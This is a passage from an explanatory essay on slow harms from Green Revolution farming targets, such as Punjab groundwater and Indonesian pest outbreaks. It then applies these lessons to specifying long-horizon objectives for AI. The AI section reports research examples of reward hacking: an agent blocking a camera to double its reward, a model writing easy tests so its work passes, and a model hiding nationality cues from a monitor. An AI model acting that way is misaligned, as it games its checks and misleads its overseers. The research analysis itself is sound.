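| Glyphosate-tolerant crops | 1996 | 1996, resistant ryegrass | From 1996, herbicide trials that nobody pooled until the 2020s | None in the US | Dozens of resistant weeds |
| Bt crops | 1996 | Before launch | Yearly insect tests by seed companies | 1996, refuges | At least 31 cases of resistance |
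| Dairy cows' fertility | 1960s | 1986 | 1960, calving records | 2003, fertility added to the index | Partly recovered |

The dash marks a date that is still unclear, and several other dates are approximate. The 1968 warning concerned India as a whole. No one is required to follow the dairy index, but its 2003 revision changed the scores that breeders use to choose bulls.

Punjab passed a law 40 years after the first warning, and dairy breeding got a fertility rating 17 years after Freeman's warning. Delays like these are common. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws on cases that include asbestos, overfishing and mad cow disease. In many of them, effective action came years or decades after someone had identified the problem, and in some it took over a century.

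Four things went wrong in the farming cases, often several in the same place. Indonesian officials promoted insecticide for years without comparing sprayed fields with unsprayed ones, so they had no measure of the harm. American milk recorders noted calving dates, but the score for bulls did not include fertility. Iowa's farmers decide how much nitrogen to spread, while people in Des Moines pay to remove the nitrate from their water. A better policy comes too late to undo the damage where a hilltop has lost its topsoil or weeds already resist glyphosate.

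Suharto acted quickly once he saw the figures, banning 57 insecticides within weeks of the scientists' visit, so better measurement would have helped Indonesia much sooner. Punjab's government already had years of well readings and the first Johl report, and it still made electricity free eleven years after that report. Better measurement there would mostly have confirmed what the government already knew.

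Persuasion did not achieve much in Punjab either. Singh (2009) reports in *Act to Save Groundwater in Punjab* that scientists and officials repeatedly urged farmers not to transplant rice before the monsoon. Farmers still transplanted 65% of the crop by mid-June in 2004–05 and 48% in 2007–08. In 2008, the first season of the ban, the share fell to 23%. The ban's effect on groundwater is harder to judge. Figures in a National Green Tribunal document show that the water table fell by 84 centimetres a year between 2000 and 2008 and by 53 between 2008 and 2017, but average rainfall also rose from 39 to 52 centimetres between the same periods.

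### Could anyone have known?

In January 1968, two months before Gaud named the Green Revolution, Swaminathan warned the Indian Science Congress about its dangers. He quotes the speech at length in *Science and Our Agricultural Future*. He said that unscientific pumping of groundwater would lead to "the rapid exhaustion of this wonderful capital resource", that indiscriminate spraying could upset the biological balance, that farming without conserving the soil would ruin it, and that planting one or two varieties over large areas would spread disease.

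That list looks more useful now than it was at the time. The speech gave no rates, dates or danger levels, so a minister could not have told which problem to tackle first. Swaminathan also said that neglecting the soil would ultimately create deserts, and that the whole course might lead to "an era of agricultural disaster", but harvests kept growing. Punjab could not check the groundwater warning until it began measuring water levels in its wells five years later.

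The European Environment Agency distinguishes societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where someone has it but the people deciding do not. Most of the agency's cases include institutional ignorance, which is easier to fix because it requires better communication rather than a discovery.

Only two of the farming cases come close to societal ignorance, and only for a time. In the late 1960s few people understood that spiders kept the planthopper rare. By 1982 researchers had shown that spraying could cause outbreaks, but the Indonesian government did not ban the insecticides until 1986. At Los Baños, the soil's organic matter had not declined, so the obvious measurement would not have revealed the problem.

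In the other cases, people mostly could have known about the harm earlier, or didn't know only because nobody looked. Calving records existed long before anyone used them to rate bulls, and someone had already reported resistant ryegrass when Monsanto's scientists called glyphosate resistance unlikely. The agency describes a worse example from Britain. Scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, but the government did not start researching whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989, and meanwhile reassured the public by pointing to the absence of evidence. The research eventually showed that cows did pass it on.

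The timing of the harms was usually the part people could not have known. Nobody in 1970 could have said how many years nitrate would take to reach the Gulf, and scientists still disagree about it.

### How long a slow change takes to show

Even a careful observer has to wait until a trend stands out from the ordinary ups and downs. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the wait, which they developed for measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet light. With monthly readings, it is

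years = [(3.3 × σ ÷ ω) × √((1 + φ) ÷ (1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here ω is the change per year, and σ is the noise (the standard deviation of the readings around the trend). φ measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it, from 0 for independent readings towards 1 for readings that hardly change. The 3.3 comes from requiring a 90% chance of finding a trend at least twice as large as its standard error, which measures its uncertainty.

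A harvest comes once a year, which gives a twelfth as many readings. The wait is then longer by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3 times. For independent yearly readings:

| Measurement | Change per year | Noise | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, fast decline | 1% | 10% | 24 |
| Yield, slow decline | 0.2% | 10% | 69 |
| Water table | 0.5 m | 1 m | 8 |

The middle row is (3.3 × 10 ÷ 0.2)^(2/3) × 2.3, or about 69 years. A fall of half a metre a year is realistic for Punjab, where *Assessing the Impact of Preservation of Sub Soil Water Act, 2009* (2020) found an average fall of 0.43 metres a year across the state over 22 years, and 0.59 in the centre.

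By the time anyone could be fairly sure of the 1% decline, the field would have lost about a fifth of its yield. On a real farm, better seed and more fertilizer might hide the trend entirely. Over the same period, the water table would have fallen four metres, a drop that no change to the crop would have hidden.

Reading a well every month helps less than it would if the readings were independent, because this month's water level is usually close to last month's. Independent readings would show the fall in about three and a half years. When the correlation between consecutive months (φ) is 0.8, Weatherhead and colleagues put the wait at 6.7 years, not much shorter than with yearly readings.

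Comparing two neighbouring plots helps more. Weather causes much of the noise in yields and affects both plots alike, so the difference between them varies less than either yield. If the comparison cut the noise from 10% to 4%, the 1% decline would show in 13 years instead of 24. This is the main statistical argument for keeping an unsprayed or unfertilized strip beside the field.

Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden jump in the data, such as one caused by a new instrument, can add 50% or more to the time needed to detect a trend. Punjab's groundwater records contain many small jumps of this kind. *Groundwater Depletion in Punjab* (Singh, 2011) reports that when a well dried up, observers moved to another in the same village, and that the network of about 600 wells used 1,842 different wells over 33 years.

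### An average that hid the fall

Those records also show why regions need to be examined separately, since the state average combined a falling water table in one area with a rising one in another. In the central rice belt, the June water table fell from 5.7 metres below ground in 1973 to 8.0 in 1990 and 14.6 in 2005. In the south-west, where much of the groundwater is unfit for crops and farmers rely on canals, it rose from 12.1 metres below ground to 5.4 by 1999, waterlogging some of the land.

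| June readings, 1973–1990 | Fall per year | Noise | Years to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Punjab | 0.137 m | 0.50 m | 12 |
| State average | 0.074 m | 0.44 m | 17 |

The noise figures come from the scatter of Singh's yearly readings around the trend. By this calculation, the decline was detectable in central Punjab by about 1985 and in the state average by about 1990. Wet and dry years tend to come in runs, so detection would probably have taken somewhat longer. Still, the Johl committee reported in 1986, about as early as the central readings alone could have justified.

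Pest resistance needs a different kind of measurement because it doesn't grow in a straight line. In the one-gene example, only 1 caterpillar in 10,000 was resistant after 228 generations, 30 generations before the toxin failed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a laboratory would have to test about 30,000 caterpillars on Bt plants. By then, however, 1% of the gene copies were already resistant, and most were in caterpillars that the toxin still killed. A DNA test of 150 caterpillars, which carry 300 copies of the gene, would have the same chance of finding a resistant copy. But scientists would have to know which gene to look for.

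The stocks most worth monitoring refill slowly, shrink without a visible effect on yield, and can be measured practically while plenty is left. Groundwater fits best, provided officials report it by district. Resistance genes come next where scientists have identified them. For soil, a permanent unfertilized strip is probably more informative than a yearly carbon test. Inbreeding in cattle is the easiest to track, because breeders can calculate it from pedigrees before a calf is born. Measuring nitrogen in rivers detects the problem too late, so officials would do better to monitor the surplus on the fields.

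### Stocks, budgets and indexes

The two ways to find out whether an aquifer is shrinking are to measure its water level and to draw up a budget, subtracting the water that comes out from the water that goes in.

Singh took the first approach, multiplying the fall in the water table by the area of land and by 0.2, his estimate of the share of the ground's volume that water can fill. This gave an average loss of 2.4 cubic kilometres a year between 1990 and 2005. The state's yearly shortfall in earlier budgets was 9.9, 12.7 and 15.4. The periods differ, but even Singh's figure for 1999–2005, when the loss had risen to 5.4 a year, is little more than half the lowest budget figure.

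Groundwater budgets are prone to error because they subtract one large, uncertain number from another. The state's 2008 water policy put recharge at 21.4 cubic kilometres a year and pumping at 31.2, a gap of nearly 10. If recharge were 10% higher and pumping 10% lower, the gap would be about 4.5. The official percentages for over-exploitation also come from budgets. Down To Earth reports total recharge of 19.14 cubic kilometres for 2025–26, of which officials count 17.29 as available. Pumping was 152% of available recharge and 138% of total recharge.

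Despite this, a budget has the great advantage that it can show a farm is doing harm this year, before the stock has changed enough to measure. It also shows which inputs to cut, whereas a falling water table shows only that someone is taking too much. This is why the Dutch could use their nutrient accounts to bill each farmer, though the accounts also gave farmers a reason to misstate what was in their manure. It is probably best to manage by the budget and check it against the stock every few years. If the budget shows an aquifer losing 10 cubic kilometres a year and well measurements show 2.4, regulators should find the reason for the difference before they issue fines.

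Of the three approaches, only an index such as net merit can replace yield as a target. An index puts a price on each trait and adds them up, so it can be used to decide how much grain to give up for how much water. But it also has every fault of its parts. Net merit used a misleading measure of fertility to rank bulls until 2026, and it still gives no weight to pain. An index works best when people roughly agree on the prices of its parts. Economists can estimate what a day's delay in conception costs a farmer, but the value of Punjab's groundwater in 2050 depends on a discount rate and on who will be farming there.

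### Triggers, reviews and independent measurement

A government can decide in advance how it will respond if a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose Punjab had passed a law in 1973 that would restrict rice once the June water table had been more than two metres below its 1973 level for two years running. Based on Singh's readings, the restriction would have started in central Punjab in 1993, fifteen years before the real one. If officials had used the state average, it would have started in 2001.

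Without the two-year condition, the law would have taken effect in the centre in June 1988, after a single bad reading. That year brought excessive rain and floods, and by October the water had risen by about two and a half metres. Farmers could reasonably have argued that the alarm was false, although the long decline was real. Waiting for a second reading avoids such apparent false alarms, but here it would have delayed the law by five years. A sensible-looking threshold is also easier to pick once the data are in, and a legislature in 1973 might have chosen four metres.

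An automatic trigger also has to withstand opposition from the people it hurts. Punjab's farmers had enough political power to win free electricity, and they could presumably have had an automatic limit on rice repealed unless it came with compensation. A rule can also have unintended effects as conditions change. Denmark's nitrogen quotas, for example, became stricter without anyone deciding to tighten them.

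Scheduled revision copes better with change. Breeders expect regular revisions of net merit, and nobody has to prove there is a crisis first. But a review can achieve little, as when the Gulf task force reached its 2015 deadline and postponed it. A review does more good if the old policy lapses unless someone renews it, because delay then no longer favours those who gain from the present rules.

Both arrangements need figures that people can trust. Indonesian officials understated the planthopper damage, so a trigger based on their reports might never have gone off. Using observers whose careers did not depend on the harvest would have been a cheap improvement. The GRACE satellites provided data that did not come from people with a stake in the harvest.

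Independent monitoring isn't enough if people don't believe its results. The European Environment Agency recounts that a satellite programme set up to watch the ozone layer detected a major loss over Antarctica, but its analysts dismissed the readings as suspect. Scientists confirmed the ozone hole in 1985 through an experiment they were running for other purposes. It would help to agree beforehand on who must investigate a strange reading and what happens in the meantime. Britain's Swann Committee, which reported on antibiotics in livestock in the late 1960s, specified which precautions should come before further research and which after. Its advice was influential at first, but officials later neglected most of it.

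Independent measurement seems the best of the three arrangements to start with, because it is fairly cheap and the other two depend on it. It would probably have been enough in Indonesia, but Punjab also needed a commitment that was hard to undo and money for the farmers who would lose out from it.

### How often are warnings false?

Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, so some actions will turn out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for cases in which governments had regulated a risk that did not exist. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from critics of regulation, and confirmed four. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

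Only one of the four false alarms came from farming, and it was about losing yield. A fungus called southern corn leaf blight had damaged American maize, and in 1971 the Department of Agriculture wrongly expected it to return and destroy much of the harvest, so it decided to have more maize planted.

Hansen and Tickner counted a warning as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger, so their count of 4 in 88 does not show how often warnings in general are false. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led some British parents not to vaccinate their children, but it falls outside the definition because no government restricted the vaccine. Their claim that critics of precaution often call real or undecided risks false is better supported.

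Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* examines a fairer sample of warnings, drawn from 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971. With a generation's hindsight, the sociologist Allan Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. If warnings about farming were as reliable, acting on all of them would do more good than harm on average as long as a needless response did less than about 1.4 times (18 ÷ 13) as much harm as a needed one did good. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were true more often than those from government agents or campaigners, and that the amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true.

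By that standard, Freeman's warning about dairy fertility deserved attention, and the claim that 60 harvests remained deserved checking. But the rule is only a rough guide, because Mazur counts Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, as a citizen and journalist.

The size of the response matters as much as the number of false alarms. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread, and some people died as a result. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but others thought distribution would then take too long. Slow harms allow more time to prepare and wait for evidence. A government that suspects an insecticide of causing outbreaks can leave a few hundred fields unsprayed for a season, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

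### Choosing cases with hindsight

These farming practices are worth studying because they all did some harm, but looking only at harmful practices can make the harm seem more foreseeable than it was. For each warning that came true, people may have forgotten ten that did not.

The objection also has a psychological version. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how likely that outcome had seemed beforehand. The evidence is more mixed than the finding's reputation suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the study, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Even so, the finding is a good reason to rely on what people wrote at the time rather than what seems obvious now.

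Swaminathan in 1968, the Johl committee in 1986 and Freeman in 1986 each identified the mechanism that later did the harm, before the worst of the damage occurred. In Punjab and Indonesia, the government also had evidence from its own fields years before it acted.

But these documents can't show how often such warnings come true. Measuring that would require a list of all the warnings about farming made in a given year, such as 1968, including those that didn't come true. The most prominent warning of that period was of mass famine, which didn't happen. The warning may have been wrong, or it may have helped prevent the famine, since governments responded by spreading the new seeds. Harms that people prevent seldom become case studies. Mexico's wheat breeders, for example, foresaw that rust would overcome their varieties and replaced them in time to avoid a disaster that might have become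 another case study.

The selection therefore weakens any claim about how predictable such harms are in general. It matters less for explaining why these governments and industries were slow, because the record shows what they knew and when.

### Was yield the wrong target in a famine?

The strongest defence of choosing yield as the objective is that the people who chose it had no time for anything else, and that the benefits outweighed the falling water tables. A ten-year delay of the Green Revolution might have cost US$83 trillion, far more than any plausible value for Punjab's lost groundwater, and children would also have died.

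The defence holds for the late 1960s, but it is weaker as a justification for omitting safeguards, because most of them would have reduced grain output little or not at all. Indonesia's rice harvest grew after the insecticide ban. Checking 600 wells twice a year takes no land out of production. A fertility rating would have slowed the rise in milk yields only slightly. Rice in Punjab is the main exception, since growing less of it would have reduced farmers' incomes and the national grain stock.

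No one knowingly accepted the delayed harms, because a programme that scores only the season's harvest never requires anyone to consider them.

The better choice can also change over time. In the earlier example of one field, at a 5% discount rate, draining the water (policy A) was worth 170 tonnes and living within the rainfall (policy B) was worth 160, so A was better. Suppose the farmer gets one chance to reconsider, after ten years. A now has 15 good harvests left instead of 25, so continuing with it is worth 152 tonnes, while switching to B is still worth 160. B is now the better choice, even though the farmer was right to choose A and neither the discount rate nor the facts have changed. If the famine has also passed and the farmer now discounts at 3%, switching to B is worth 267 tonnes and continuing with A is worth 226.

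Yield was a reasonable target in an emergency, but it had no end date. By the mid-1980s, Indonesia was growing enough rice for itself, and a committee had advised Punjab to plant less rice. Punjab made electricity free in 1997, thirty years after the drought that had justified putting yield first.

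## Specifying long-horizon objectives for AI

A mathematical model of AI supports the idea that a target such as yield needs an end date. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, found that when people give a capable machine a score to maximize that leaves out some of what they care about, the machine can do good for a while and then do unlimited harm. They also found that revising the score in time can prevent the harm.

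### A score with parts missing

In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The score counts only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the score.

One of their examples is a system that recommends videos or articles. The company cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each, variety and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero:

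| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the company ends up worse off than it began.

The loss is small here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or harmful on balance, as is usual when each extra unit of something is worth less than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. An aquifer can only run dry, so Punjab's loss has a limit, though it may still be severe.

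They also show that a better score counts the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource, and that the person should change it when that ranking changes. At the start of the example, resources spent on revenue add seven times as much value as resources spent on variety, so the score is a good one. At the best point, resources add the same value whichever of the four attributes they are spent on, and the person should stop the machine or give it a new score. Governments were in a similar position. They put yield first in 1966 and were still doing so in the 1990s.

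Revising the score is guaranteed to help only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time between revisions. If the machine can waste resources, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch off immediately. The guarantee also requires the person to see every attribute at each revision and know what it is worth. Slow harms make that unlikely, and the model does not include any delay between an action and its effects.

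### A longer horizon

The simplest way to fix a score that leaves out the future is to count more years. In the simulated Pennsylvania fields, agents trained on a single year earned less and less when they farmed for five years, while agents trained on five years did not.

This works only when the harm eventually lowers the score itself, so it doesn't protect a river downstream.

A longer horizon also rewards long chains of actions that nobody wants. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an agent that moves boxes around a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera brings extra reward only several moves later, so agents trained to look one move ahead didn't learn to do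 it, while agents with long horizons did.

The agents that looked one move ahead relied on guidance about which moves were useful. When the researchers made this guidance less accurate, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. So the best horizon was sometimes long enough to finish the task but too short to discover the trick.

### Prices, limits and penalties on side effects

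If designers know which stock is at risk, they can penalize the system for drawing it down or limit how far it may do so. In the earlier example of one field, a penalty of more than half a tonne of grain per unit of water was enough to favour the sustainable crop in the first season. With a limit, designers don't have to set a penalty, but someone has to choose the level, and the system has no reason to use less than the limit allows.

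Neither helps with a stock that nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine keeps every omitted attribute constant, any increase in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalizing side effects in general, for instance by lowering the system's score if the world differs greatly from how it would have been without the system.

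Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, doubts that such impact penalties prevent mistakes about cause and effect. The system estimates its impact with the same model of the world that it used to make the plan, so if the model is wrong, the penalty is wrong too. His example is killing birds because they eat crops, without considering that they also eat other pests. He adds that the results of such mistakes may become obvious only after a long delay.

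The objection is strongest when the model fails to predict the change at all. Anyone could have predicted that insecticide would kill spiders in Indonesia's rice fields, but few people knew that this mattered. A penalty for killing any animal would have discouraged spraying even if nobody understood the planthopper. But a general penalty also discourages useful changes. A strict enough one would have prevented the Green Revolution, which altered the soil, water and insects of whole countries.

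### Rating advice after its consequences

People usually rate an assistant's advice before they know how it turned out. Their rating is partly a forecast, so an assistant can raise it by making its advice sound better than it is. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulate the consequences with another AI model and collect the rating afterwards.

They tested this mainly in a simulated shop. A customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution can't see the specifications and has to ask the assistant. In ordinary training, the evaluator rates the assistant as soon as the customer has chosen, whereas in the new method the evaluator first learns whether the chosen television has 8K resolution.

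They measured how good each choice was as follows. Buying nothing counts as 0 and buying an unsuitable product as −1. Buying a suitable one counts as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a $400 model would have done gets 0.8. In the main experiments, another language model played the customers and evaluators. The researchers then recruited 200 people to try assistants trained in the two ways:

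| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. The assistant trained on delayed ratings also did better on standard tests of truthfulness, although its training covered only shopping.

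The simulated facts don't depend on what the assistant said, so it can't earn a better rating by misdescribing the television, even if the simulation is inaccurate. But an inaccurate simulation can still teach the wrong behavior, as the imagined rice simulator without spiders would. In the shop example, the important fact was already in a table, and the customer learned it shortly after buying. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, more complicated chains of consequences will need a more elaborate simulation, and they haven't shown that the method works for harms that take years to appear.

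### Predicting late results from early ones

Economists often face a similar problem, because they must judge a school or training programme decades before its effects on people's careers are complete. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a prediction of the late one. Suppose smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In older records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each point in reading with one 0.3 points higher. The predicted effect on graduation is then

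4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The prediction is valid under three conditions. Pupils in small and large classes must be comparable, as they would be if researchers had assigned them at random. Class size must affect graduation only through the two test scores. And the link between scores and graduation must be the same for these pupils as for those in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that ran in four places. They set aside the long-term results from one place, Riverside, and predicted them from its early results and the records of the other three. With six quarters of data, their prediction came close to the actual effect on employment over nine years.

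Seasonal yield would fail the second condition. Heavy pumping lowers the water table, which reduces the harvest in year 26, but the first year's harvest doesn't reflect this. Adding the depth of the water to the early measurements could fix the prediction, provided the older records included some farms that had run out of water. A good set of early measurements for a slow harm therefore has to include the stock being depleted.

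Internet companies have the most experience with such predictions because they run thousands of short experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run, or the reverse. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

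This is reassuring, but soil and professional skill can take much longer than two months to decline, and companies seldom run experiments long enough to see a slower reversal. The known exceptions are worrying because their early results later reversed. Facebook removed some of the rules that kept low-quality posts out of the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

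An early measure is safer for comparing two products than as a reward for training. Sigerson and colleagues describe a company where people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. If a team then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides related evidence. Its combined index of early results gave good estimates of the effect on 18-month revenue after the first month, but a policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

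Workshop participants concluded that nothing replaces well-run long experiments. Companies can learn a lot from only a few, because even one can show whether their early measures correctly predicted the long-term result.

### Approval before the results are in

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to get foresight without rewarding an agent for long chains of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for all the rewards that follow it. In their method, MONA, it earns

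immediate reward + an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later.

The overseer can be a person, a group of experts or another AI model. It must judge whether the action looks like a good idea without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer understands why each step helps.

The researchers tested this on language models in two tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, and then wrote poor programs. With MONA, its training score was lower, but its programs did better on the researchers' hidden tests.

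In the other task, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more sceptically for some nationalities, which let it infer nationality when it made the decision. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this.

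The researchers then replaced the original approval with the result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task. The hidden signals came back because summaries that leaked nationality led to better results. The researchers see this as a reason to avoid feedback based on outcomes, including the kind Liang and colleagues use.

The two groups address different problems. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't stop an assistant from flattering a user in a single reply, and showing people the consequences seems most useful in that case. An agent that takes many steps has more opportunities to influence the results people will judge it by, so judging its steps in advance seems safer.

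Slow harms are a problem for both methods. An Indonesian official approving each step in 1975 would have approved the spraying. The overseer needs to learn from past outcomes, such as those from sprayed and unsprayed plots, even if no single action is rewarded for its own result. This is probably a reasonable compromise, but over many rounds of training it would again favour actions whose results merely look good.

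MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with a trained model. In his best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Most of that gap may be due to shorter training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

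### Limiting how hard a system pursues its score

All these remedies try to improve the score. Another approach is to accept that the score will be wrong and pursue it less hard. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the most formal argument for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that a sufficiently capable system that maximizes a fixed score based on outcomes will end in catastrophe unless the score contains a very large amount of information about what people want. They define catastrophe as a result below some safety level, which can be no higher than what a system that knew nothing would achieve. Such a system, like an untrained robot that falls over, would be useless but mostly harmless.

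The amount of information required, in bits, is at least

D ÷ p.

Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about one particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. The outcome used is the easiest one, meaning the one with the highest average chance. D measures the gap between the safety level and the result of maximizing an arbitrary goal. D is about 2.3 bits if true value runs from −1 to 1, the safety level is 0.5, and maximizing an arbitrary goal yields 0.01. If p is one in a billion, the score must then contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

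People would have to make at least 2.3 billion choices between pairs of replies to supply that much, since each choice carries at most one bit. That is a lot, but not obviously impossible. Marklund and colleagues have a far larger requirement in mind. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the score might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured the numbers that go into the proof's formula.

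The assumptions matter at least as much as the numbers:

| Assumption | Why it may not hold |
|---|---|
| People fix the score before the system learns about the world | Developers can revise it, which Marklund and colleagues expect to help |
| The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another | Someone who dislikes a poisoned river will probably dislike a poisoned lake |
| Which outcomes are possible has nothing to do with which are good | People may partly shape their wishes around what is possible |
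| The system knows the world fully and maximizes the score exactly | Current systems do neither |

Marklund and colleagues relax the second assumption by grouping similar outcomes and giving each group a single value. They argue that the requirement stays just as large, but this depends on the outcomes in each group being about equally possible or impossible. If the groups are broad, a capable system could probably reach some outcome in a good group in almost any situation, so p would be close to 1 and the formula would require only a few bits. The theorem would then no longer show that the score was dangerous, though that wouldn't make the score safe.

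So the theorem shows that a fixed score can become more dangerous as the system maximizing it improves, even if the same score was useful to a weaker one. It doesn't establish that capable AI will end in catastrophe.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Even if the score contains very little information, some score pursued with the right amount of restraint does better than a system that knows nothing, under a mild condition. The following example is much simpler than their model. Suppose a system begins by choosing an ordinary plan 90% of the time, a good plan 10% of the time, and a plan that exploits a loophole once in a million times. The score gives these plans 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −10. Training multiplies the odds of each plan by e^(pressure × score):

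| Pressure | Good plan | Loophole | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.05% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 97% | 0.4% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 97% | 2.9% | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 1.18 | −0.99 |
| 12 | 38% | 62% | 1.62 | −5.8 |

The best of these pressures is 6, but the score keeps rising at higher pressures, so designers can't find the best pressure by watching the score. Trial and error wouldn't work either if the loophole did its damage 20 years later. In practice, developers stop training early or penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

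A different kind of restraint is to stop rewarding improvement once a result is good enough. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single score with many separate requirements, each with a threshold. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. A farm policy might have to produce enough grain, keep the water table steady and keep nitrate below a limit, with no reward for extra grain.

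They also keep some requirements out of training to test whether the system meets standards it wasn't trained on. With their simplest method, about 3,500 new requirements, drawn at random, are enough to estimate the gap between training and new requirements to within 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that people put in the collection, and in 1970 few people would have thought to include one about spiders.

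### Can a system be both far-sighted and restrained?

The case for a longer horizon conflicts with the case for restraint. A system that ignores year 26 can't account for an aquifer that is empty by then. But maximizing a fixed score that includes year 26 still rewards any trick that raises the score within those 26 years.

The catastrophe theorem's formula suggests how a longer horizon could be worse, although the theorem doesn't prove that it is, because horizon length isn't one of its variables. Suppose a system has a one in ten chance of bringing about any particular one-year outcome, and each year is independent. Its chance of bringing about any particular ten-year outcome is then one in ten billion. With the value of D used above, the information required would rise from 23 bits to 23 billion bits. This exaggerates the increase if people value later years much as they value earlier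 ones, because the score's information about one year would then apply to the others. But together with the camera experiment, the calculation is a good reason not to assume that a longer horizon has no downside.

Restraint alone isn't enough either. Punjab's farmers drained their aquifer by ordinary methods, without exploiting a loophole. A restrained system scored on one season would still favor the water-intensive crop, choosing it only a little less consistently. Designers can use a longer horizon to correct an omission they know about, and restraint to limit the damage from omissions they don't.

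The best compromise is probably to judge plans over a long horizon but search for them over a short one. A water agency could have hydrologists propose twenty pumping plans they understand, then use an AI model to estimate each plan's results over 50 years. This is much safer than asking a system to find whatever plan maximizes 50 years of profit, though the agency could miss an excellent plan that no hydrologist would think of. A wider search makes sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo.

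Putting a price on the stock of water has a similar effect. It counts effects on year 26 in this year's score, so the system doesn't need to plan that far ahead. This is a simple form of MONA's approval, since people estimate in advance what a unit of water will be worth later. It seems the best of the remedies for stocks that people know about and can measure.

### Independent evaluators

Someone also has to check whether a system is causing slow harm. Outside organizations such as the non-profit METR and Apollo Research have tested models from leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

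An evaluator working inside a company could also examine its training methods and records, much as the examiners that regulators place inside banks can look beyond published accounts.

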